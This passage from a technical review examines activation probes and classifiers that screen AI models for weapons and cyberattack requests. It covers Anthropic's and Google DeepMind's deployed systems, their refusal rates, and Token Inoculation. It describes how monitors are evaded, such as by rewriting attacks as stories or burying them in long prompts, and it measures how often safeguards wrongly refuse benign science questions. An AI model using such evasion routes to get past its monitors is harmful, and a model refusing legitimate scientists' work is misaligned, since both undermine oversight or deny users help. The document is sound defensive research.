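| Qwen3.5 9B | Malicious or benign | 0.95 | 34.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | None | 0.92 | 17.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | A or B | 0.94 | 35.3% |
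| Gemma 4 12B | Malicious or benign | 0.95 | 42.0% |

Asking for a classification raised the AUROC by up to about 0.04, and the meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones. Naming the real classes mattered more at a strict threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, where the Llama probe caught about half of the harmful prompts instead of less than a third. David and Fomin caution that measurements at a single threshold are noisy and treat the direction of this result as more reliable than its size. The gains were small for Qwen, whose AUROC was already high.

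In Gemma, the added text seems to make the probe's inputs more similar across harmful prompts from different datasets. The researchers computed a separate harmful-minus-harmless direction for each dataset. These directions were close to perpendicular without an instruction, but a request to classify raised their average cosine similarity from 0.18 to 0.90. A direction computed from some datasets therefore worked much better on the others. Llama and Qwen already had a direction that transferred well, so increased similarity between datasets can't explain the gains in Llama.

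David and Fomin also tested probes that combine activations from every token, including attention probes. In the main layers they tested, the instruction to classify the prompt as malicious or benign raised the AUROC of these probes by about 1.7 points on average, while the irrelevant fact about the ocean raised it by about 1.5. For this type of probe, most of the gain may come from giving the model a little more text after the user's prompt, rather than from asking it to classify the prompt.

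How well a probe appears to work also depends on the measure used. Fomin's probe for Llama 3.1 8B caught only 42.8% of HarmBench at the default threshold when it had not been trained on that dataset. In the later study, a probe on the same layer of the same model, with no added instruction, had an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench. The setups differ somewhat, but a probe can evidently rank most harmful prompts above most harmless ones even when its threshold is wrong for a new dataset. This may also explain some of the collapse that Wang and colleagues reported on unseen datasets, because they measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, though changing the threshold wouldn't fix a probe that scores questions about bread as highly as questions about bombs.

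David and Fomin only partly answer Wang and colleagues. They show that an easy change can make probes detect more harmful prompts from unfamiliar sources, at least in two of three models. They also argue that the meaningless labels rule out one of the earlier objections, that probes merely react to trigger words, because the gain persists when the instruction contains no such words. But Wang and colleagues were concerned about trigger words in the user's prompt, which are still there. The results with meaningless labels show where the gain comes from, but not what the probe responds to in the request.

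David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness, and they didn't repeat the test with cleaned prompts. Their harmless examples came from general chat and instruction datasets, so a probe could do well on them by detecting alarming subjects. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on this test could still have a high false-alarm rate on questions from microbiologists.

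## Activation probes in deployed assistants

A probe that raises many false alarms can still be useful if a second detector checks its flags before the system refuses a request. Anthropic and Google DeepMind published detailed accounts of systems that work this way in January 2026. Anthropic's system screens for help with CBRN weapons, and Google DeepMind's research concerns cyberattacks.

### Where the probe fits in Anthropic's system

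Anthropic calls its screening systems Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic conversations based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals. The first version, from 2025, used two language models, one to check the user's prompt and one to check Claude's reply. It required 23.7% more computation, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which announced the newer version.

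*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system. Anthropic first used a single "exchange" classifier that checks the reply together with the prompt, because some replies look harmless on their own. This made the system harder to get around but increased its compute use by half. Anthropic then added a smaller model that screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the exchange classifier. This and other efficiency gains reduced compute use to 27.8% of what the two-model design had needed. The smaller model accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to process every exchange, whereas a probe can do the same screening with almost no additional compute.

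### Scoring a reply while Claude writes it

The probe is linear, but it uses more of the model than the single-layer probes in most earlier studies. At each token t, the system joins the activations from all of Claude's layers into one long list ψ_t and computes

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

The result z_t is a logit, which the sigmoid function turns into a probability. A positive logit means the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe that used every layer missed about 1.4% of attacks, and probes that used fewer layers missed more.

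A user sees Claude's reply as it appears, so the probe can't wait for the end. It produces a score at every token, and one flag blocks the rest of the reply. A single odd token could therefore cut off a harmless answer. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues train the probe on an average over 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens in a 16-token window have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 13. The average is (−45 + 13)/16 = −2, so the spike causes no flag. If all sixteen tokens had a logit of 3, the average would be 3. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

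Once the probe is running, the system uses a slightly different average, where a is a fixed number between 0 and 1:

s_t = a·z_t + (1 − a)·s_{t−1}

This has a similar smoothing effect, but the system needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The training labels raise a harder problem, because they apply to whole exchanges and don't show where the harm begins. If two exchanges open with the same chemistry question and only one later turns hazardous, the probe is trained on that opening once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless". An ordinary loss is then lowest when the probe gives the harmless opening a 50% probability of being harmful.

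The team's solution is to weight each position by how harmful the probe currently rates it:

L = Σ_t w_t × BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k / τ)

Here y is the exchange's label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which grows as the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. The constant τ, which the team set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour the highest scores. The table shows the calculation for three short exchanges, each with averaged logits at only three positions.

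| Exchange | Averaged logits | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but only at the end | −4, −4, 4 | 2.68 | 0.02 |
| Harmless throughout | −4, −4, −4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, with a false alarm at the end | −4, −4, 4 | 1.35 | 4.02 |

The ordinary loss heavily penalizes the probe for correctly rating the opening of the harmful exchange as harmless. The weighted loss gives the opening almost no weight, because exp(−4) is tiny compared with exp(4). It also triples the penalty for the false alarm, which suits a system in which one flag ends the reply. Attacks succeeded most often when the team used neither the averaging nor the weighting, and least often when they used both.

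The weighting protects the harmless opening of a conversation that later turns hazardous, as well as harmless conversations that start the same way. It helps less when a microbiologist's harmless questions resemble hazardous ones throughout. The result then depends on whether the training data contained enough harmless questions like hers.

### Adding a second opinion

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the probe's computation using Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which they assume has 46 layers and 4,096 numbers in each layer's activation. The probe does one multiplication and one addition per number, so each token takes 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

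The team compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful CBRN information. They set every detector's threshold so that it flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The probe stopped more attacks than the smaller classifier and almost as many as the larger, which they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often.

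The paper mentions this last result in one sentence and gives no figure, but it matters a great deal for legitimate users. The detectors had the same flag rate on WildChat but still differed on scientists' requests, so matching flag rates on general chat doesn't ensure that they match on science. The result also fits the earlier studies, where probes often reacted to vocabulary that harmless and hazardous requests share.

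The full system doesn't refuse on the probe's verdict alone. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained as a classifier, and combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the system refuses when z_final is above 0. A biology question with a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −4 gets 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, so Claude answers it. If the probe's logit were 4, the total would be 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4, and the system would refuse, although the classifier rated the question as clearly harmless. The classifier can correct many of the probe's false alarms, but not when the probe's logit is high enough to outweigh its own.

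Anthropic averaged the scores of the probe and a separate classifier. Their rankings of attacks were less similar than those of two separate classifiers, so each could make up for some of the other's mistakes. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. The team chose the best weights for this comparison using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

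### A month of Claude's traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the finished system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a "shadow" deployment, which normally means that the new system runs alongside the existing one without affecting what users see. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of those exchanges, leaving 0.05% of all traffic flagged. Refusing everything the probe escalated would have blocked about 110 times as many exchanges as refusing only what the full system flagged.

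Anthropic invited people to attack the system. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability, but no method that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to all eight test questions.

The paper compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported for the original classifiers in 2025, a drop of 87%. The comparison in its own table of results is less favorable. The table gives computing costs relative to the team's version of the older two-model design.

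| System | Computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic had cut the refusal rate well below 0.38% before it added the probe. The probe-based system refused 0.014 percentage points more traffic than the previous system. The probe's tendency to flag benign science may partly explain the increase, but so may differences in traffic, because the team tested the systems on different Claude models and the refusal rates come from different periods.

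The probe's main benefit was that it used little compute. In the previous design, the larger classifier handled roughly 10% of traffic and accounted for about 6.4 of the 27.8 points of compute. Reducing its traffic to 5.5% would lower this to about 3.5 points. That is the new system's total, so the probe adds almost nothing. Anthropic estimates that screening would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

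### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

At a 0.05% flag rate, the system would flag 500 of every million exchanges with Claude. The published figures don't show how many exchanges are hazardous. If ten in a million are, and the system catches all ten, the other 490 flags are false refusals, so 98% of the system's refusals are wrong.

The false-positive rate in this example is 490 out of 999,990 harmless exchanges, or 0.049%. It is close to the flag rate of 0.050% only because hazardous exchanges are assumed to be so rare. If 400 of the million were hazardous and the system caught them all, the flag rate would still be 0.050%, but the false-positive rate would be 0.010%, and only a fifth of the refusals would be wrong.

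Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Anthropic's wording is accurate enough if hazardous requests are very rare. Confirming this would require counting how many of the flagged exchanges were harmless, and the paper reports no such count.

If exchanges haven't been labeled as hazardous or harmless, the flag rate still limits the possible number of false refusals, because a system that flags 500 exchanges can't wrongly refuse more than 500. But it doesn't show how many hazardous requests the system misses. If ten exchanges in a large sample were hazardous, a program that flagged 500 at random would have the same flag rate and would probably miss all ten.

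An average over all traffic can also hide a high rate of false refusals in a small group. Suppose that 10,000 of the million exchanges concern microbiology, and that 400 of the 490 false refusals fall on them. Microbiologists would then have 4% of their harmless exchanges refused, about 80 times the overall rate, compared with about 0.009% for everyone else. These numbers are invented, but some imbalance of this kind is likely with a probe that flags benign science more often than other detectors do.

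### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this imbalance, though for computer security instead of biology. They trained probes on activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Unlike Anthropic's system, these probes check only what the user sends.

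The team's main difficulty was long prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but training probes on them cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, mostly because the activations don't fit in the processors' memory. The researchers therefore wanted probes that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones, which the standard designs failed to do.

A probe that averages its score over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long prompt. Suppose the request has 200 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. With 800 other tokens, the average is (1,000 − 800)/1,000 = 0.2, just above a threshold of 0, so the probe flags the prompt. If the user puts the same request next to 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average falls to about −1, and the probe misses it.

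Taking the highest score instead of the average solves that problem but makes the probe vulnerable to stray high scores, which become more likely over a million tokens. The team chose a compromise that computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their scores for much the same reason, and *Segment-Level Coherence* (2026) proposes improved pooling specifically for CBRN probes.

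The table shows the percentage of attacks each detector missed and the percentage of harmless prompts it flagged. The last row shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers asked to classify the prompts.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 11.4 |
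| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 16.8 |
| Attention probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 7.0 |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 14.1 |

The ordinary attention probe, which Kantamneni and colleagues had found better than last-token probes, missed seven out of eight long attacks. A probe can therefore do well on short prompts and still miss most attacks in long documents. Cunningham and colleagues limited their comparison of detectors to 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how Anthropic's probe would do at the lengths where Google's early designs failed.

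The harmless security questions, such as requests to explain a famous data breach or check code for weaknesses, are the closest equivalent to a microbiologist's questions. At the same threshold, the selected probe flagged 6.7% of them but only 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. The percentages suggest that there were only about 150 security questions, so the 6.7% probably represents about ten errors. Still, every detector in the table flagged these questions far more often than ordinary prompts.

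This was partly a deliberate choice. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by weighting each kind of error: 50 for flagging ordinary prompts, 5 for missing attacks and 2 for flagging harmless questions that resemble attacks. They explain that real attacks are very rare, that false alarms on ordinary prompts should almost never happen, and that occasional ones on security questions are acceptable. The validation data they used for this contained no security questions of this kind. A company has good commercial reasons to set its thresholds this way, since most customers never ask such questions, but the people who do ask them get most of the false alarms.

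The researchers also tested pairing a probe with a language model. Their version uses two thresholds, t_0 and t_1:

- if the probe's score is below t_0, treat the prompt as harmless;
- if it is above t_1, treat the prompt as an attack;
- otherwise, ask the language model.

When the language model handled 8% of prompts, it and the probe together made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, though the uncertainty was large. Anthropic's system sends every high-scoring exchange to a second classifier, whereas this one acts on the probe's most confident classifications without another check. This saves computation but leaves the probe's confident mistakes on harmless questions uncorrected.

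Deliberately disguised attacks were a problem for every detector. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed 20.7%. This result conflicts with Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can trick a model's output much more easily than its internal representations. The two companies tested different probes on different subjects, so Anthropic's claim may hold for its own system, but it isn't true of probes in general.

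Google DeepMind has since used these findings to deploy probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. The paper gives no flag or refusal rate, so the deployment's results can't be compared with those from Anthropic's month of traffic.

Kramár and colleagues also didn't test weapons. They expect many of their findings to carry over to other kinds of misuse, but their additional experiments covered subjects such as ethics, truthfulness and news. On those datasets, whose training and test examples were alike, the ordinary attention probe did about as well as any other design, so the best design evidently depends on the task. The problem with averaging should still carry over to weapons, because averaging would dilute a short hazardous question in a long collection of biology papers just as it dilutes a short attack in a long program. The exact error rates are much less likely to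 carry over, since they depend on how closely harmless and harmful questions resemble each other in each field.

### What developers disclose about probes

By July 2026, Anthropic was describing probes as a standard part of its safeguards. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that a probe screens all traffic for harmful cyber requests and passes what it flags to a trained language model. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic modelled this system on the Constitutional Classifiers and gave extra weight in training to long tasks that Claude carries out with little supervision.

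The card is less specific about weapons. It mentions "real-time classifier guards" for chemical and biological risks. For chemical weapons, it also mentions classifiers that block high-priority content with no legitimate use. It doesn't state whether these guards include a probe. Cunningham and colleagues designed their probe for CBRN requests, so the guards may well include one, but the card confirms a probe only for cyber.

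OpenAI has described a first stage that detects subject matter instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite its 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, in which a fast classifier determines whether content is related to biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then judges the content that is. The first stage will send every microbiologist's question to the second. This does no harm as long as the second stage judges hazard well. Anthropic's probe aims to detect harm from the start, so it can escalate less traffic, but its false alarms also count towards the final score.

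According to Anthropic, when a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which has less biological capability, instead of refusing it outright.

The Opus 5 card also reports that the model refuses 0.09% of benign requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.47% in Anthropic's own app. Neither figure includes refusals by the probes, because Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in production. The deployed system could therefore block a scientist's question that the model answered in testing. A reader would need the combined rate for the model and its safeguards to estimate how often real users are wrongly refused.

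Anthropic has compared how often different safeguards block defensive and potentially offensive work on finding software vulnerabilities. It used its monitoring probes to sample relevant requests and a language model to grade them, while preserving users' privacy. A biology probe could collect microbiology questions in the same way, including those that Claude answered, and graders could count the harmless ones that the safeguards blocked. The sample would leave out questions that the probe failed to recognise, but it would give a false-positive rate for the people whom a weapons safeguard is most likely to refuse by mistake.

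## Separating hazardous from benign questions in the same field

Safeguards have the most trouble with harmless questions that share their vocabulary with hazardous ones. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) examined SAE features linked to refusal in Google's small Gemma models and found them active while the model answered 82 of 100 benign biology prompts, so they may detect biology rather than hazard. This is weak evidence, because the study was a one-person hackathon project and DeLeeuw selected the features statistically without confirming what they represent. But commercial systems seem to have a similar problem. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that most configurations tested refused routine biology tasks more often than tasks with a concealed hazard.

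In 2026, a team that included Anthropic staff tried to fix this by training a probe to depend less on individual words. A team at the South Korean company NAVER instead retrained the model to refuse fewer harmless questions.

### Why probes react to keywords

The training loss for Anthropic's probe gives most weight to the part of an exchange that scores highest. According to *Segment-Level Coherence*, this encourages the probe to rely on a few words. If a harmful exchange names a dangerous pathogen, a high score on the name alone makes the loss small, so the probe learns little from the rest of the text. The name then scores just as high when it appears in a novelist's request for help inventing a disease.

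Adding more harmless science to the training data might seem the obvious remedy. But Anthropic's data already contained a substantial amount of it, and the probe still raised false alarms. The team therefore changed the loss. As in Anthropic's system, the probe averages its token scores over windows of 16 tokens, which gives a value z̄_t for the window ending at token t. The new method takes the K windows with the highest values and averages them:

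z_exchange = (1/K) Σ z̄_t, over the K highest-scoring windows

The team set K to 8, so a harmful exchange has a low loss only if several windows score highly.

They also added a penalty for isolated spikes:

p_t = sigmoid(z̄_t / 2)

μ = Σ_t p_t z̄_t / Σ_t p_t

penalty = Σ_t p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ_t p_t

The extra loss term is the variance of the window scores, with more weight on high-scoring windows. The team multiplied it by 0.01 and added it to the loss only for harmless exchanges, because the evidence in a harmful exchange can occur in separate places, such as a request and a later follow-up.

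This example uses invented scores for six non-overlapping windows, with K = 3. The old loss is the weighted loss from Anthropic's system.

| Exchange | Window scores | Old loss | Top-3 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, one spike | 6, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Harmful, spread-out evidence | 3, 3, 3, −2, −2, −2 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Harmless, one spike | 6, −2, −2, −2, −2, −2 | 5.99 | 1.08 |

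The old loss rewards a probe more for one large spike on a harmful exchange than for moderately high scores on several windows. Top-K averaging reverses this, but it also penalizes a spike in a harmless exchange less, because the low-scoring windows dilute it. The variance penalty offsets a little of this effect. The variance in the last row is about 15.5, so the penalty adds 0.16 to the loss, but it would add nothing if all six scores were equal.

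The overlap between real windows weakens the argument for the method. One extremely high-scoring token raises the scores of all 16 windows that contain it, so it could still fill all eight places in the average. The equations alone therefore don't guarantee that the probe needs evidence from more than one part of the text, and the case for the method depends on how well it works.

### Tests in biology and chemistry

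The team trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One biology test combined about 7,000 attempts to get harmful CBRN information with 11,000 harmless WildChat conversations. The other used Bio-Conv, an in-house collection of biology conversations, some of which violated policy. In the chemistry tests, the harmful examples were 895 attempts to get help with chemical weapons, and the harmless ones included exam questions, research problems and 895 chemistry questions from WildChat users.

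In the biology tests, the new method increased the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes. The wording suggests a relative gain, which would mean catching about 54% of harmful exchanges if an earlier probe caught 40%. But the figure may be in percentage points, like the 16.80% gain reported alongside it.

That second figure is for log-space AUROC, a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% and gives the strictest thresholds more weight. Random guessing would score about 2%. The table shows how each change affected this measure, in percent, averaged over the test sets for each subject.

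| Training method | Biology: Llama | Biology: Qwen | Biology: Gemma | Chemistry: Llama | Chemistry: Qwen | Chemistry: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's windowed probe | 56.5 | 55.2 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Anthropic's probe | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Anthropic's probe, with variance penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Top-K | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
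| Top-K, with variance penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

Top-K averaging raises the biology scores by 12 to 17 points, and the variance penalty adds another 2 to 3. When the team applied the penalty to harmful exchanges as well, the chemistry scores fell slightly.

With Llama, the top-K probe improved most on Google DeepMind's design when the harmless examples were also about biology, which the averages don't show. On Bio-Conv, the biology set, the probe scored 68.3% and Google DeepMind's design scored 19.6%. When the harmless examples came from WildChat, the scores were 96.0% and 93.4%.

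The gains in chemistry were only 2 to 3 points, and for Llama they were about as large as the variation between training runs. One possible reason is that the chemistry training data already paired harmful and harmless questions. For each combination of a rule, a persona and a situation, the team had a version of Claude Sonnet 4 write a harmful question and a harmless one on a related topic. This would fit Kale and Vishwanath's results with closely matched examples. Changing the probe's input made more difference in chemistry than changing how it learned. Reading the output of the MLP steps instead of the residual stream raised the score by 7 to 12 points.

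The choice of harmless examples also greatly affected the results. The Llama top-K probe scored 99.9% against MMLU science questions, 87.6% against random WildChat conversations, and only 68.0% against WildChat chemistry questions, which suggests that exam questions are a poor substitute for what chemists actually ask.

Another test used words associated with biological weapons in innocent settings, such as crossword clues, translations and spelling corrections. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the prompts, and the team kept the 448 that another model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe did worse on this test than on the main biology tests. The top-K probe beat Anthropic's earlier design by 1.5 points of ordinary AUROC with Llama and 2.7 with Qwen, but it ranked second among the probes with both models. A fine-tuned language model that read the text also did worse, so probes aren't the only classifiers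 that rely on keywords.

### Long expert conversations

The top-K probe still has trouble with long professional conversations full of technical terms. In the toy example, if a microbiologist's harmless conversation scores 3 in all six windows, the top-3 average is 3 and the variance is zero, so neither change to the loss distinguishes it from sustained planning of an attack. Training would lower such scores if the data contained enough similar harmless conversations, but the probe would then depend on its harmless examples as much as it did before these changes.

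Most of the probes also wrongly flagged questions about a computer game in which the player spreads a disease. The hazardous theme runs through the whole of such a conversation, so requiring more evidence doesn't help. The probe would have to detect that the advice applies only to a game.

The labels in the Bio-Conv test record whether a conversation violates policy, although the paper's title refers to harmful intent. Many of the harmful examples elsewhere came from people Anthropic had invited to test its safeguards, most of whom presumably did not want to build a weapon. The probe therefore learns to recognise prohibited content rather than the user's purpose.

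### Teaching a model the answers it should refuse

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) of NAVER argue in *Mark, Don't Erase* that a model refuses too broadly when its training teaches it only to refuse. Their method, Token Inoculation, also trains the model to predict the hazardous answer, but only after a reserved token that users' prompts normally don't contain.

The idea comes from inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. In a toy example from *Inoculation Prompting*, every training reply is in Spanish and capital letters. If the training prompts tell the model to speak Spanish, it learns to write in capitals but still replies in English once that instruction is removed. Research published by Anthropic applies the same method to models that learn to cheat on coding tests.

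Token Inoculation has two stages. First, the model continues its original training on 5,000 biology documents from the WMDP "forget" collection and 10,000 Wikipedia documents. The reserved token appears before each biology sentence with a high enough hazard score:

a = mean(e on manipulation sentences) − mean(e on clinical sentences)

hazard score = cos(e, a)

Here e is a vector that a separate small model computes for a sentence. The manipulation sentences contain terms from genetic engineering and related laboratory work, and the clinical ones contain terms from medicine and public health. At a threshold of 0.15, the token marked 40.5% of the sentences.

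The second stage is fine-tuning on three kinds of example: 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the reserved token and the answer, 500 of the same questions without the token and with a refusal, and about 7,000 ordinary questions and conversations. The token is absent in use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions. The training is meant to keep the model answering harmless questions by teaching it to connect refusal with a particular kind of answer rather than with the whole subject.

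The hazard score is crude. In one document, it flagged a sentence of ordinary medical knowledge about which immune cells control the Epstein-Barr virus. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on how closely a sentence's wording resembles their keyword lists.

### Scores beside RMU and ordinary refusal training

The main tests used Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over three training runs. The MMLU column covers biology, virology and subjects outside science and engineering. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of WMDP accuracy removed and the share of virology accuracy kept.

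| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU subjects | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | – |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 0.831 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 0.688 |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9 | 47.9 | 0.421 |

Token Inoculation did better than RMU, the unlearning method, on both tests. Refusal training alone suppressed the most WMDP answers but also made the model much less useful. Its disadvantage is hard to measure precisely because its results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.353 on the combined score, and an appendix gives its average as 0.642 instead of 0.421.

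The pattern was less consistent in other models. Token Inoculation came out ahead on the combined score in all five that the team tested, but its WMDP accuracy ranged from 17.4% to 30.2%. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, RMU kept more of the MMLU score, 56.0% compared with 49.8%.

The difference from RMU is clearer when the model has to write an answer. Lee and colleagues removed the answer options from the questions and had other models grade Qwen2.5-14B's replies.

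| Method | WMDP refused | WMDP wrong | Potentially hazardous replies | Virology correct | Virology refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5% | 56.7% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 87.9% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| RMU | 0.4% | 91.2% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| Refusal training alone | 94.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |

RMU rarely refused. It mostly gave wrong answers, but even a wrong answer can contain details that would help someone cause harm. On the 142 questions whose correct answers the graders considered most hazardous, 38.7% of RMU's replies contained such details, compared with 8.5% for Token Inoculation. Refusal training alone had the lowest rate, 2.8%, so Token Inoculation trades some safety for answering more virology questions.

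### The overlap between virology and WMDP

To compare how the model represents the two kinds of question, Lee and colleagues took the activation just before the response at layer 45 of 48. They reduced each activation from 5,120 numbers to two, using the two directions along which the activations varied most. They then drew a region containing 90% of the WMDP biology questions, and 43% of the 166 MMLU virology questions (about 71) fell inside it.

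In the model trained only to refuse, the refusal boundary ran through the overlap between the virology and WMDP questions, and the model refused 97 of the 166 virology questions. With Token Inoculation, the boundary moved to the edge of the WMDP region, and the model refused only 33 of the virology questions. It refused about a third of the virology questions most similar to WMDP, compared with up to all of the WMDP questions at the same position.

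The 43% figure illustrates the problem, but other measurements of virology questions could give a different result. Questions that overlap in two dimensions may be easy to separate in the other 5,118. The measurement also used models that had just undergone refusal training, and it took activations from the end of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group mainly by whether the model will refuse. Activations from an earlier position might overlap less.

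False refusals fell substantially, from 97 to 33, but 33 of 166 is still 20%. In another test, with the prompts in the model's usual chat format, the inoculated model refused 25.3% of virology questions and 20.4% of general biology questions, while the original model refused none. The inoculated model refused only 0.1% of questions outside science and engineering, so a company that tested it only on those subjects would miss nearly all of the unwanted refusals.

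The comparison with refusal training did not test the effect of adding answered, harmless questions from university-level biology. The ordinary examples in both training sets were general conversations, common-sense questions and school science. A developer worried about false refusals would naturally add harmless questions from the same field, and the team did so when they applied their method to computer security, because the model otherwise tended to refuse harmless security questions. Without a similar test in biology, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from teaching the model hazardous answers and how much a few thousand harmless virology questions would have achieved.

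### Does knowing more help a model refuse more selectively?

Lee and colleagues make the broader claim that a model refuses more precisely when it knows more about what it must refuse. They tested this by changing the share of correct answers in the 2,000 questions with the reserved token, using five levels from 30% to 100%, and training five models at each. They measured

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions) / (refusal rate on WMDP questions)

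Selectivity is 0.75 for a model that refuses 20% of benign questions and 80% of WMDP questions, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often.

The team excluded one run because it refused too few WMDP questions or too many virology questions. Across the other 24, selectivity tended to rise with the model's WMDP accuracy when the reserved token was present. The rank correlation was 0.54, where 1 means the two orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. A version with longer written answers gave a correlation of 0.68 across 15 runs.

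The experiment is sensible, but its moderate correlation doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge. A model trained on wrong answers may still encode the right ones but have learned to give wrong ones after the token. Wrong answers could also make the training data less coherent, which might make refusals less selective even if knowledge had no effect. The team set the share of correct answers, but the 0.54 correlation is between selectivity and the resulting accuracy, which other differences between runs also affect. In the version with longer answers, the correlation between selectivity and the assigned share was lower, at 0.52.

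It is also unclear why inoculation works. Riché and Warncke warn in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that researchers can misread inoculation results if they don't control for differences between training and test prompts. A model may learn to behave one way when an unusual pattern is present and another way when it is absent, whatever the pattern means. Lee and colleagues partly address this. When they skipped the marking in the first stage and used the token only in fine-tuning, the combined score was 0.701, compared with 0.831 for the full method. The marking therefore helps, but most of the effect remains without it.

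The top-K study offers some indirect support for the claim about knowledge. Its probes performed near chance on text in ciphers that the model couldn't read. After the team taught the model the ciphers, the same probes reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.99 without retraining. A probe can only use information that the model has computed, so hazardous questions may well be harder to detect when the model doesn't understand them. This is a reason for caution about removing hazardous knowledge from a model whose activations are also used to detect such questions.

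### What the multiple-choice questions measure

Li and colleagues designed the WMDP questions to only approximate dangerous knowledge, so a model that refuses them may be refusing material that a biology student could legitimately want, yet the refusal still counts as a success on the test.

Farrell and colleagues had already found that a model can guess some of the answers from the options alone. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), three models all answered 405 of the WMDP biology questions (31.81%) correctly this way. Lee and colleagues' open-ended test avoids this weakness.

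MMLU virology is flawed in a different way, because many of its questions contain errors. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 of them and found errors in 57, including 33 where the answer key was wrong. The original Qwen model's score of 53.6% therefore probably understates its knowledge of virology, and small differences between methods on this subject mean little. The refusal counts of 97 and 33 are more reliable because they don't depend on the answer key.

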